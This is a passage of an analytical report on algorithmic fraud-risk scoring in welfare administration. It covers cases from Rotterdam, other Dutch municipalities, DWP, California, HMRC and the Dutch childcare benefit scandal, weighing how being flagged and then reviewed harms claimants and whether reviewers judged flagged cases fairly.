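As with DWP's advances, a person's chance of losing money at any agency that selects cases is the chance of being selected multiplied by the chance that the review ends in a loss. Suppose a city pays benefits in the north and the south, and one claim in ten contains an error in each area. The software selects 4 per cent of northerners and 1 per cent of southerners, and reviews go against 25 per cent of the people selected, wherever they live. Then 1 per cent of northerners and 0.25 per cent of southerners lose money, so northerners are four times as likely to lose money even though the reviewers are even-handed.

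In this city, reviewers check 400 northerners and rule against 100, and they check 100 southerners and rule against 25. Even if all 125 rulings were right, the city also checked 300 northerners and 75 southerners whom reviewers cleared. Any harm to them came from the check itself, so a fuller formula has to include it:

expected cost = chance of selection × (cost of the check + chance of a loss × size of the loss)

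The claim that a system only flags people is about their chance of a loss, which depends on the reviewer. But everyone selected bears the burden of being checked, which starts before a reviewer has decided anything.

Selection also repeats. If each year's selection were independent, a northerner would have a 34 per cent chance of at least one check in ten years (1 − 0.96¹⁰), against 10 per cent for a southerner. A learned score spreads checks less evenly than this. People's age, language and family history change slowly, so the same people are likely to be selected again while others never are.

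The cost of a check ranges from an entry in a file, such as SyRI's stored risk reports, to months without income.

### Interviews and home visits

Rotterdam's model gave some residents a much higher chance of selection than others. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED ran the model and described the results in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). They began with an invented 30-year-old man with typical traits. He ranked 16,815 out of 30,000 people, ordered from least to most suspicious, and roughly everyone above 27,000 was at risk of investigation.

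The journalists then changed his traits one at a time. Changing his sex to female moved the profile up 4,542 places. Adding two children moved it up another 2,134, and the end of a long relationship another 3,267, to 26,758, just short of the cutoff. Trouble paying bills added 1,959 more places and put it over. None of these facts breaks a rule, and trouble paying bills is a common reason for needing welfare.

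The pattern was similar for real people. Among the roughly 12,700 people in the model's training data, parents were slightly more than twice as likely as non-parents to score in the top tenth. People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to do so as those who had. The city had already investigated everyone in this data, so the ratios may differ among all recipients. The data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative group, yet youth raised scores more than any other trait.

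The journalists also asked how often investigators had found breaches in each group, but the city declined to say. So outsiders can tell that the model exposed parents to more investigations, but not whether parents broke the rules more often.

The clearest individual case is Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill 61-year-old woman whom the model selected in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), she had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. Investigators took more than five months to close the case and found nothing wrong. They had also cleared her in 2015, before the model existed. She told the journalists that the investigations had driven her to suicidal thoughts, but a record of final decisions would show no effect on her.

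Other cases are better evidence about investigations than about the model. A man whom the journalists call Oran spent three years contesting a €6,000 demand before he cleared his name and got the money back. His file showed that the city had picked him as part of a check on single men, although his risk score was also in the top 15 per cent. In another case, investigators searched a mother's laundry and toothbrushes and asked her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint, but the journalists did not report how the city had chosen her.

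Rotterdam investigated up to 6,000 people a year, and the model selected at most a third of them. The rest came from random selection, tip-offs and themed checks such as the one on single men, so the city can fairly argue that the model did not create these investigations. Its director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, also said that human consultants always assessed flagged people and decided whether to remove benefits. But that assessment was the investigation, so the safeguard itself put a burden on the people flagged.

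The city could change the consequences of being selected without changing the model. It issued 2,400 penalties in 2019 and 749 in 2021, as it relaxed some of its rules and tried to treat claimants more humanely. The pandemic may also have contributed to the fall.

Other Dutch municipalities tied a person's treatment more closely to the score. More than a hundred of them used the "fraudescorekaart" (fraud scorecard), a spreadsheet and a short program that the national employment agency made available more than two decades ago. Journalists reconstructed the scorecard, and Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* lists indicators such as driving a taxi, living in a low-income neighbourhood and level of education. Nobody had validated the calculation externally. Recipients with high scores often faced extra checks, including unannounced home visits, and some municipalities treated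 people with high and low scores drastically differently.

Tamara, a young woman in the municipality of Horst aan de Maas, had frequent checks and home visits while on benefits, and said that the constant surveillance harmed her mental health. When she filled in the scorecard for the journalists, she scored high, partly because of her debts. They could not confirm the score the municipality had recorded, but her treatment closely matched its protocol for high scores.

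Under a protocol like that, an official may still decide fairly whether Tamara broke a rule, but her score has already determined how often officials visit her home. If the score has no proven connection with fraud, the municipality is allocating home visits according to people's jobs, debts and addresses. The agency withdrew the scorecard in 2020, but some municipalities kept using DPS-Matrix, a separate product containing the same calculation. Four of them told Lighthouse Reports that they would stop.

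### Suspended Universal Credit

A check harms a claimant far more when the agency stops payments first, as the Dutch tax authority did with childcare benefit. A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows that DWP did the same with Universal Credit.

In May 2020 DWP set up a Risk Review Team to act on claims that its intelligence unit had flagged as a high fraud risk, because it feared that organised criminals would exploit rules relaxed during the pandemic. Stevens reported in *Risky business*, for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, that by February 2022 the department had suspended 174,000 claims in this way and restored 5,346 of them, about 3 per cent.

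Gangs may have made most of the claims under false names, which would explain why few were restored, since nobody would have come forward for the false ones. But the other 97 per cent may also have included genuine claimants who were still waiting or had given up. DWP said it had no data on the average length of a suspension.

Some of the claimants were certainly real. The MP Kate Osamor told Parliament that 29 of her constituents had lost their payments, one of them for 11 months, and that all 29 were Bulgarian. DWP replied that nationality played no part in its risk scores, but also that it could not report the nationality of the people it had suspended. (The IMA later looked into nationality and the processing of advances, and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action.)

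Stevens also describes a client of the charity who had the right to live in Britain. DWP stopped her payments over a doubt about an earlier period, then took six weeks to ask her for information. She sent it within days, asked for updates more than 30 times and involved her MP, but her money was still on hold six months later. Cases like hers reach MPs and charities because they have gone badly, so they show what could happen but not what usually happened.

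Claimants had little legal protection during the wait. They could not appeal against a suspension because it is not a decision about entitlement. Jamie Thunder of the charity Z2K called this a catch-22 in Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*. The only legal challenge was judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. DWP told staff in its guidance not to suspend payments where this would cause hardship, but its letters in suspected fraud cases left out the usual invitation to report hardship.

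By January 2024, DWP had stopped suspending Universal Credit claims while it checked them for fraud. The BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* quoted Neil Couling, a senior official, telling MPs: "We used to suspend all the cases, and now we don't suspend." He credited feedback from claimants and politicians, and said that staff could check claims faster after clearing a backlog. DWP would still suspend the claims of people who did not respond.

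Two weeks later the minister Paul Maynard described a wider exception in a written answer to the UK Parliament, saying that DWP might also suspend payments where there was "a high risk of fraud and/or error". That could cover many of the claims Couling was talking about, since a flag is an estimate that the risk is high.

There is also little written record of the change. When a member of the public asked for the document that had told staff about it, DWP produced only general guidance on suspensions. After a complaint, the information regulator, the ICO, accepted in its *Decision notice* (2024) that DWP probably held nothing more. Staff may well have stopped suspending claims routinely, and the one-day median delay for flagged advances in 2024-25 is consistent with that. But a change that exists only as habit is easy to reverse. When Couling spoke, DWP had never disclosed how many claims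 its software had flagged or how many suspensions had followed.

### California's frozen claims

During the pandemic, fraudsters used other people's identities to claim unemployment benefits in California on an enormous scale, mostly from temporary federal programmes that lacked the state's basic safeguards. The state's Employment Development Department responded with a mass suspension of accounts on New Year's Eve 2020, which locked many people out. ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* reported that claimants then had to verify their identity, and that so many tried at once that the process slowed further.

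The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers, later put the number of stopped claims at 1.1 million. CalMatters' *How California mistreated its working families* (2022) quotes the analysts, who wrote that the department and a contractor had flagged the claims as potentially fraudulent and did not warn the workers.

More than 600,000 workers with legitimate claims eventually passed the identity check after weeks of missed payments, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). So at least 54 per cent of the flags were wrong. The average state benefit was about $330 a week, so a worker on that amount who waited four weeks went without $1,320. If all 600,000 received the average, the freeze withheld almost $200 million from them each week.

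The share of wrong flags may have been even higher, because a claimant's failure to respond is weak evidence of fraud. The analysts noted that the department counted state claims as fraudulent when workers did not confirm their identity on request. Some of those workers had already used up their benefits and had little reason to respond. Others may have given up after failing to send in their documents.

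The freeze also made the statistics harder to interpret, because a count of people leaving the system does not distinguish someone whose claim was frozen from someone who found a job. More than 10 per cent of claimants left California's unemployment system in December 2020, and *March 18th Analysis of CA UI Claims during the COVID 19 Pandemic* identifies frozen claims as a likely part of the reason. Many workers had also exhausted their federal benefits.

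The department was facing an emergency, and unflagged workers waited too. It delayed payments to roughly 5 million people during the pandemic, according to the Legislative Analyst’s Office's *Improving California’s Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). But workers in the freeze had already been receiving money, and they lost it without any finding against them.

### Child benefit and travel records

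The most recent large case is from the UK, where the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC had no reliable way of noticing when a family moved abroad. It therefore sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which matched them against airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

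HMRC knew that travel records could not establish where anyone lived, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Airlines supply the details before departure, so the data includes people who never boarded. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked HMRC's payroll records first and dropped 527 of 4,183 matches because the claimant had a current job. They opened enquiries into the other 3,656, stopped payment at once, and found 61 per cent of those claimants ineligible.

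The experienced staff were not available for the full launch in August 2025. HMRC brought in temporary workers, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office search had also grown from one year of travel to five without HMRC noticing. By the end of October HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants. Those who had travelled to European Economic Area countries, probably the majority, received a form with 73 questions.

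Many of the flags had ordinary explanations. The Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) reports that one family had booked a trip to a wedding in Norway that never took place, and that another family's child had a seizure at the departure gate. When people flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the Irish land border, only their outbound journey was recorded. HMRC eventually found that 744 of the 826 claimants it had flagged in Northern Ireland (90 per cent) were eligible.

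John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, sent MPs the latest count for the whole exercise in September 2026:

| Position at | Confirmed eligible | Ruled ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% |
| End of December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

So about three in five of the families whose money HMRC stopped were entitled to it. The hit rate changed so much because HMRC cleared most eligible families by the end of the year and ruled on most of the others in January and February. The cases closed by Christmas therefore made the system look far worse than it was.

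Earlier counts were different. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* put the number of wrongly suspended families above 17,000, before HMRC had finished its enquiries. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* put it at over 8,000, which appears to leave out 5,327 claimants whose payments HMRC restored after belatedly checking its payroll records. HMRC already held evidence that these people had jobs in Britain. (The later check was simpler than the one in the pilot, so it may have let a few ineligible claimants through.)

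HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end entitlement, and that staff took each of those steps. This flag-only claim may well be accurate about who acted, but the process required staff to suspend payments whenever they opened an enquiry. Staff involvement did not protect the roughly 14,400 eligible families whose payments were stopped.

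In March 2026, HMRC changed how it uses the flag. It now checks payroll records first and gives claimants a month to respond before suspending payments. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries this way and closed about 650. In almost half of the closed cases the claimant was ineligible, so the gentler process had not obviously made the checks less productive.

Stopping payments at the outset had saved little compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the whole exercise saved. Child benefit for a first child was £27.05 a week in 2026-27, or about £117 a month. If every family had claimed for one child, giving a month's notice before stopping payments would have cost HMRC about £1.1 million in payments to the 9,300 ineligible families, which it could have tried to recover as debt. Again assuming one child per family, each month of suspension withheld about £1.7 million from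 the 14,400 eligible families.

### Delay and denial

Agencies can answer much of this by saying that they delay payments rather than deny them. HMRC apologised to eligible families and backdated their payments. California's workers could reopen their accounts, and DWP's typical flagged but honest applicant for an advance waits one extra day. Money paid to a criminal using a false name is rarely recovered, while an honest claimant eventually receives everything. On this view, protecting public funds justifies a short interruption, and its effect on honest people is temporary.

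Backdated payments almost make up for missed ones if a household has savings. Suppose two households each miss £600 a month for three months and then receive £1,800 in one payment. The household with savings spends them, replaces them and loses a little interest. The household without savings borrows at 40 per cent a year. It owes £600 in the first month, £1,200 in the second and £1,800 in the third, and pays £120 in interest that backdating does not return. If it can't find a lender, it may fall behind on the rent, and the landlord may act before the agency pays.

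In Rotterdam, a mother of three whom the journalists call Imane lost her benefits for a month in 2019 after fraud investigators questioned her. After paying the rent she had no money left, so she borrowed food from neighbours and asked her 16-year-old son to find a job. The model ranked her as high risk, though the journalists did not establish that her score prompted that investigation. They also did not report whether the city ever repaid her. A repayment would have helped, but it would have come too late to buy food that month.

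Some delays were also long. HMRC confirmed about 1,600 families as eligible only after the end of December 2025, at least two months after it stopped opening enquiries in that exercise. It could not tell the auditors how long claimants had waited on average to get their payments back.

HMRC told the auditors that it had received few complaints and paid little compensation (£3,200 to 51 people by April 2026). This is some evidence that most families coped, as one might expect with a benefit that many better-off families also receive. But claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, and about one in 280 of the families whose payments were wrongly suspended did so, so the figure also depends on how many people knew about the offer and had the energy to pursue it.

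A delay can also become a denial. HMRC ends the payments of people who do not reply, and DWP suspends them. Those who do not reply will include people who have emigrated and invented claimants, but also some people who moved house, were ill, or felt unable to answer 73 questions. DWP accepts that difficulty with English can delay the restoration of some claimants' benefits. An eligible person who gives up loses the money for good, even though no reviewer has found anything wrong with the claim.

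### Data that would settle the question

An agency can test this by comparing people it selected with similar people it did not. DWP may already have what it needs for an experiment, because its blind review includes a random sample of low-scoring requests for advances. Chance therefore decides which low-scoring applicants face a reviewer and which ones software can approve. DWP could compare the two groups' days waited, refusals, abandoned requests and later debts. Any difference too large to be chance would be an effect of selection alone. The result would cover only low-scoring applicants, and flagged applicants might fare worse.

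Rotterdam's list could also be used to compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it. Their scores were almost identical, so if the city investigated strictly by rank, later differences between the two groups in income, debt or health would mostly come from the investigation. The comparison is possible only if the city kept the rankings and can link them to later records.

At the end of October 2025, HMRC opened about 370 enquiries without stopping payments. Comparing these cases with the families it had suspended just before would not isolate the effect of suspension, because HMRC also checked payroll records first and sent the 370 a shorter letter.

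All of these comparisons need agencies to record more than whether a claim was right. Agencies would have to publish how long cleared claimants went without money, including the slowest cases, because a median of one day doesn't show how long the worst-off tenth waited. They would also have to trace people who never replied. A random sample of 400 non-responders would show, to within about five percentage points, what share had been entitled to the money all along.

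## Do reviewers judge flagged cases on their merits?

After the software flags a claim, a reviewer decides it. The fullest record for testing whether the flag affects that decision concerns the Dutch benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen. The office was a branch of the tax authority during the childcare benefit scandal, and ministers, consultants, members of parliament and the office itself have since examined what it did.

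### Monthly scores

The Netherlands pays rent and childcare benefit in advance, based on what people expect to earn and spend, and works out the exact amount after the year ends. Anyone who received too much has to repay the difference. In 2013, after a scandal over benefit fraud by Bulgarians, parliament wanted action and the benefits office rushed a risk model into use, according to PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), which the office commissioned. The office also hoped to spare people large debts by catching errors before it paid.

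Alexandra van Huffelen, then the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021), explained the model to parliament that November. Each month, just before payment day, the office ran the model over new claims and changes to existing ones. The model scored each from 0 to 1 according to how closely it resembled claims that staff had found incorrect. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Reviewers took as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. The office stopped running the model in November 2019, when it needed the reviewers for a backlog of objections and complaints. It abandoned the model in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law.

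New claimants whom the model selected got no money until a reviewer finished, which took from one to several months. Existing recipients kept their old amount and waited only for the increase they had requested. This is milder than Amnesty International's account, in which the authority suspended payments as soon as the model selected an application. But van Huffelen accepted that the wait could push people into financial trouble.

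PwC found that the model sent 92,882 claims to reviewers between 2014 and 2019, 66,828 for rent benefit and 26,054 for childcare benefit. Reviewers lowered or stopped 61,591 of them (66 per cent) and raised 5,929. The claimants lodged 3,700 objections and 334 appeals, according to Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study of how reviewers treated the people the model selected. That is about six objections for every hundred reductions.

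*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the finance ministry sent to parliament in April 2022, compares the childcare claimants whom the model selected with all recipients. Those selected earned €14,948 a year on average, against €38,485 among all recipients. Of those selected, 23 per cent had a partner, against 86 per cent of all recipients, and 21 per cent did not have Dutch nationality, against 4 per cent. The ministry said the difference arose partly because people on low incomes get the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments.

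The model also used nationality directly, treating anyone without a Dutch passport as a higher risk until the office removed this input for childcare in October 2018 and for rent after April 2019. Another input was the number of years since a person had received a Dutch citizen number, which roughly indicates how long an immigrant has lived in the country. The median for selected childcare claimants was 2 years, compared with 28 for all recipients. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory because less intrusive methods were available. It fined the tax authority in December 2021, partly for this.

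### How a small gap became a large debt

The consequences of a review could be far out of proportion to the error it found. In a second letter as Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), sent that December, van Huffelen described how strictly the office had applied the childcare rules until October 2019. If some information was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of their own share of the childcare bill, the reviewer could treat the whole claim as unjustified. The office then stopped the benefit, demanded all of it back, or both.

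Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,800, and the parent owes the remaining €1,200 but pays only €1,100. An office acting proportionately would reclaim about €100, but the Dutch office could demand the whole €10,800. Its standard repayment plan lasted 24 months, so the parent would owe €450 a month, more than a third of the average monthly income of the selected childcare claimants.

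A parent who could not pay that much could ask for a personal plan based on their means. The office refused this to people it had labelled as guilty of intent or gross negligence, and sometimes refused to take part in settling their debts. Van Huffelen acknowledged that officials had often applied the label without enough evidence, or too readily when the debt exceeded a certain amount. In some periods a large enough debt led directly to the label. A missing document could therefore lead to a demand for full repayment, then to a fraud label because of the amount owed, and then to the refusal of an affordable plan, without anyone having looked for intent.

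About 12 per cent of the childcare claims that the model selected (3,085 of 26,054) later carried the label, compared with 1 per cent of the rent claims. The office does not know how many of these labels resulted from the model's selections, because other checks could also lead to one. Van Huffelen nevertheless told parliament in general terms that people with the highest scores were more likely to face a large correction because the office had applied the law too strictly.

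Two parliamentary inquiries looked at the wider system. The first reported in December 2020, under the title *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law in its treatment of the parents. It blamed ministers, lawmakers and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month. The second, on fraud policy, reported in February 2024. According to Dienst Toeslagen's summary, the committee found that the model had no statistically relevant indicators and no correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. The committee also criticised the office for confusing the risk of error in a claim with the risk of fraud.

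The courts are still dealing with the consequences. In November 2026 the highest administrative court ordered the office to provide more information in cases brought by parents who suspect it wrongly labelled them (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie*, 2026). The Hague District Court has held the State liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

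Under rules this harsh, even a fair reviewer could ruin a family, so the scandal alone is weak evidence that the flag distorted anyone's judgement. Testing for that distortion requires looking at how the reviewers worked.

### What the reviewers knew

Van Huffelen told parliament that the reviewers did not know the score or the reason for a review. PwC confirmed that they could see neither, but found that they did know that the claims reaching them had scored high. The office filed these cases under the heading "high risk". DWP, by contrast, mixes low-scoring requests into its caseworkers' pile, so a request's presence there does not by itself show that it scored high.

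Reviewers first judged for themselves whether a claim selected by the model looked risky, and paid it without further investigation if it did not. PwC counted investigations of 76,222 claims, or 82 per cent of those selected. Reviewers left about 27 per cent of the selected claims unchanged.

Four in five of the investigations that PwC counted led to the claimant's benefits being reduced or stopped. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because PwC could not count investigations in which the reviewer sent no letter and changed nothing. The high share could mean that the model was good at finding errors or that the reviewers found fault with most of what they examined.

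Several employees told PwC that reviewers might have searched the evidence with extra care to confirm the high score. This is an impression from interviews, and PwC did not measure the effect. But extra care could be dangerous under the strict rules, because a reviewer could choose whether to ask for a few documents or for complete proof over a longer period.

Suppose an honest parent has a 2 per cent chance of failing to produce any one document, perhaps because a childcare centre has closed. A reviewer who asks for 5 documents will find something missing in about 10 per cent of honest parents' files (1 − 0.98⁵). A reviewer who expects to find an error, and so asks for 30, will find something missing in about 45 per cent, even though both reviewers apply the same rule with equal honesty.

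The office also lost documents. Van Huffelen acknowledged that it had wrongly corrected benefits when people did not send papers or when staff did not record them properly. These mistakes could also end up in the model's training data. For example, if people on low incomes failed to reply more often, the model could learn to associate low income with incorrect claims.

The office had some less biased examples, because over the years staff also reviewed some claims picked at random. Comparing those reviews with reviews of high-scoring claims would have been useful, but the office later chose a different comparison.

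### The office's own test

In 2024 Dienst Toeslagen examined 2,400 old files to find out whether reviewers had treated the model's selections more harshly than other claims. Half the files were the model's selections, 600 for each benefit, and the rest came from two other checks.

For childcare, the comparison group came from "High benefit, high risk", a check on claims above a certain amount. For rent, it consisted of people whose future changes an earlier reviewer had marked for manual handling. Staff who had never handled the model's cases went through the files and recorded each step, without judging whether the decisions were right. Two professors, the psychologist Rick van Baaren and the statistician Peter van der Heijden, supervised the design and the interpretation.

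The rent comparison failed because reviewers had usually checked the comparison group shortly before and still had the papers. They therefore wrote to only 12 of its 600 members for evidence, compared with 423 of the 600 people the model had selected. The office concluded that the group was unsuitable and suggested that the childcare comparison might also serve for rent, since the model's rent and childcare cases had looked alike. That argument is weak, because a check on large childcare claims shows little about how reviewers normally treated tenants.

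The remaining three groups are as follows.

| What happened | Childcare, selected by the model | Childcare, selected for a large benefit | Rent, selected by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files examined | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Office wrote to ask for evidence | 448 | 499 | 423 |
| No full reply | 221 | 197 | 186 |
| Office sent a reminder | 71 | 14 | 44 |
| Office telephoned the claimant or a third party | 96 | 77 | 44 |
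| Claimant objected or asked for a revision | 67 | 81 | 35 |
| Objection or request succeeded | 46 | 51 | 19 |
| Office entered claimant in fraud database within a year | 17 | 24 | 11 |
| Reviewer added a "treat differently" mark | 233 | 186 | 214 |

Dienst Toeslagen concluded that it found no sign of harsher handling after selection by the model. Most of the childcare figures support this. In the model's cases, reviewers sent more reminders and entered slightly fewer people in the fraud database. Dienst Toeslagen also emphasised that reviewers telephoned more often in the model's cases, 140 times against 83 across both benefits. But much of that gap comes from the unsuitable rent group, and the difference for childcare alone (96 against 77) could be due to chance. The study's breakdown by outcome adds up to only 48 calls for the model's childcare cases, so the count may not be reliable.

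The office also compared how many people in each childcare group had since been recognised as victims of the scandal, leaving out files it had selected because the person was a recognised victim. The shares were almost identical, at 146 and 145 of 500. Recognition is a poor measure of mistreatment, however. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that, according to seven insiders cited by the newspaper NRC, the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents.

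### Stopped for silence

The detailed tables contain a more serious finding about the people who lost the whole benefit. Of 100 childcare claims that the model selected and reviewers then stopped, the office had written to 92 claimants for evidence. Of those 92, 88 had not replied in full, and the office had sent a reminder to only 6 of them.

By law, the office had to ask for missing information, send a reminder and let the deadline pass before it could stop a benefit. In some procedures, staff instead sent one letter that served as a reminder and stopped the benefit. The office acknowledged that this was premature and no longer uses the letter. Similarly, in rent cases, the office sent reminders to only 9 of the 82 people who had not replied in full before their benefit stopped.

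Reviewers had been more patient with other people in the model's childcare sample. Among claimants whose benefit they had reduced, left unchanged or raised, 76 had not fully replied to the first letter, and the office had reminded 50 of them. A reminder may therefore often have saved a claim, but the evidence is only suggestive, because the office rarely reminded anybody in the comparison group, whatever the outcome.

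Most of these stops were not judgements on the merits in the ordinary sense, because the reviewers did not have all of the claimant's evidence. Of the 100 people whose childcare benefit they had stopped, 30 objected or asked for a revision, and 21 succeeded. At least a fifth of the stops in this sample were therefore wholly or partly wrong.

Reviewers' use of the "treat differently" mark also varied with the outcome of the case. The mark sent all of a person's later changes and new claims to a reviewer, and the instructions left reviewers to decide when to add it. When reviewers stopped a childcare claim, they added the mark in 91 of 100 of the model's cases and 51 of 100 of the comparison cases. When they left a claim alone or raised it, they added the mark in 10 of 200 of the model's cases and 47 of 200 of the comparison cases. The overall figures, 233 and 186, don't show either difference.

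Reviewers may have been more suspicious of people the model had selected, once they had found a reason to stop the benefit. An innocent explanation is that the check on large benefits would have caught the same person again anyway, so reviewers had less need to add a mark. The marks seldom led to new demands. Reviewers asked for fresh evidence from only 7 of the 233 marked people in the model's childcare sample, and from none in the comparison group. The office has since deleted marks older than a year and tightened the rules for adding them.

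### What the comparison could not detect

The study was designed to compare procedure and could not show whether a flag made a cut more likely. The office fixed the number of files for each outcome in advance, drawing 100 for each (stopped, greatly reduced, slightly reduced, unchanged and raised), plus 100 from recognised victims. Even if reviewers had cut 66 per cent of the model's cases and only 30 per cent of the others, the samples would have contained equal numbers of cuts.

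Both childcare groups also consisted of people whom the office already regarded as risky. If a "high risk" label makes reviewers harsher, it should do so whether it comes from a risk score or from the size of the benefit:

measured difference = effect of the model's flag − effect of the other label

If each label led reviewers to ask every claimant for ten extra documents, the measured difference would be zero. The comparison group's name, "High benefit, high risk", almost certainly gave reviewers the idea of asking for more documents.

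PwC had found that the same team of reviewers investigated both groups. From 2014 the office also ran the check on large benefits inside the model's software, using data that the model had already cleaned and prepared. The check did not use the risk scores, so the model did not select the comparison group. But the shared staff and data make that group a poor stand-in for ordinary claims.

The study also did not compare how often people in the two groups received the most severe consequences, a fine or the label for intent or gross negligence, because those records were in another system. Instead, it compared telephone calls, letters and entries in a fraud database. The office did not reassess any decisions, which it said was impossible because the rules and the available information had changed. It therefore could not tell whether reviewers had wrongly cut sound claims more often in one group.

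Van Baaren and van der Heijden stood behind the report but acknowledged a limit of its main finding. In their response on the study's last page, they wrote that the approach might have been needlessly harsh in all the groups. They advised the office to investigate what harshness is, how to measure it and what causes it. The possible causes they listed included instructions, leadership, reviewers' own biases, and the proportion of correct and incorrect claims that a reviewer receives. Someone who handles mostly faulty claims may come to expect a fault in the next one, even without seeing a score.

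So the study is reasonable evidence that reviewers handled the model's childcare cases much like other high-risk childcare cases, but it doesn't show whether they handled high-risk cases as they would have handled ordinary claims.

### Scores in other investigations

Hiding the score from reviewers gives some protection against bias, but only as long as the score stays out of other files. In December 2021 van Huffelen told parliament that the office had not used the model when it investigated suspected organised fraud, usually by examining parents who used the same childcare provider. Four months later the ministry's analysis reported that a screening team had added risk scores to its assessments of such cases.

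PwC then tried to trace the scores through about 2,300 documents and interviews with 56 employees. It found 79 of the screening team's assessments, of which 41 contained scores for more than 9,000 people in total. In three of these, the scores helped persuade the office to open an investigation, but its final reports do not record how many people lost money as a result. Officials gave the scores as the reason for another investigation, in which they examined 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15.

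The office also took part in joint inspections, in which municipalities and national agencies searched a neighbourhood for fraud. From mid-2017 it looked at a map of the model's risk scores for people in a proposed area and declined to join if too few were high. SyRI was a tool for projects of this kind, but PwC found no sign that the scores had been entered into it.

In ten of these projects, the office also used scores to nominate addresses. It nominated 107 addresses at least partly because of a score, 56 of them solely for that reason. Benefits changed at 11 of the 107 (10 per cent), compared with 31 of the 454 addresses that officials had nominated for other reasons (7 per cent). The gap is small enough to be chance, so there is little evidence that the score picked addresses better than the officials' other methods.

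Office staff could also ask for people's scores, and usually got them. Nobody kept a record of these requests, so PwC could not determine how widely the scores had spread. The office refused requests from outside.

PwC concluded that this wider use had not directly led to cuts, but had helped to decide whom the office investigated and in what order. That finding is consistent with the claim that the scores only flagged people. But when an investigator reads a high score in a fraud assessment, the score becomes part of the case against the person, and only someone who knows how the model produced it can tell how weak that evidence is.

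The Dutch benefits office still has trouble using information only for the purpose it was collected for. It uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and offers them a personal adviser. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that auditors warned in May 2025 that staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. A parent who accepted help might therefore have given evidence to the fraud team.

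### Experiments with computer advice

The Dutch files show what reviewers did, but not what the same reviewers would have done without a flag. Experiments can supply that comparison.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, described in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They gave people advice for a decision, along with other information that pointed the other way. They told some people that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people had automation bias, they should have followed the algorithm more readily than the expert, but they did not do so in two experiments with about 1,500 people or in a third with 1,345 civil servants.

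The second experiment did find a different bias. People were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. The researchers ran that experiment shortly after the childcare scandal and attributed the result to greater awareness of discrimination. If they are right, the result may not apply to officials who worked with the Dutch model before the scandal, or to officials who have forgotten the scandal ten years from now.

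The experiments are reassuring about computers in particular, but like the Dutch office's study, they compare one source of advice with another. They therefore cannot show how much a warning changes a reviewer's judgement compared with no warning. A benefits office that replaced its model with tip-offs from colleagues might get the same bias.

Evidence from daily work is less encouraging. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

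A low override rate proves little by itself, since clerks have no reason to change a correct profile. But a short questionnaire is unlikely to have profiled 99 people in every hundred correctly. If it was wrong about just ten in every hundred, the clerks, who changed fewer than one, could have corrected fewer than a tenth of its mistakes. In Michigan, many fraud findings proved wrong even when staff had taken part in them.

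The Polish system gave an answer that the clerk could accept with a click, while the Dutch model only selected files for review. A reviewer with no suggested answer has to do some work before agreeing, so the Dutch reviewers' much higher figure, 27 per cent of selected claims left unchanged, does not show that they were better judges than the Polish clerks.

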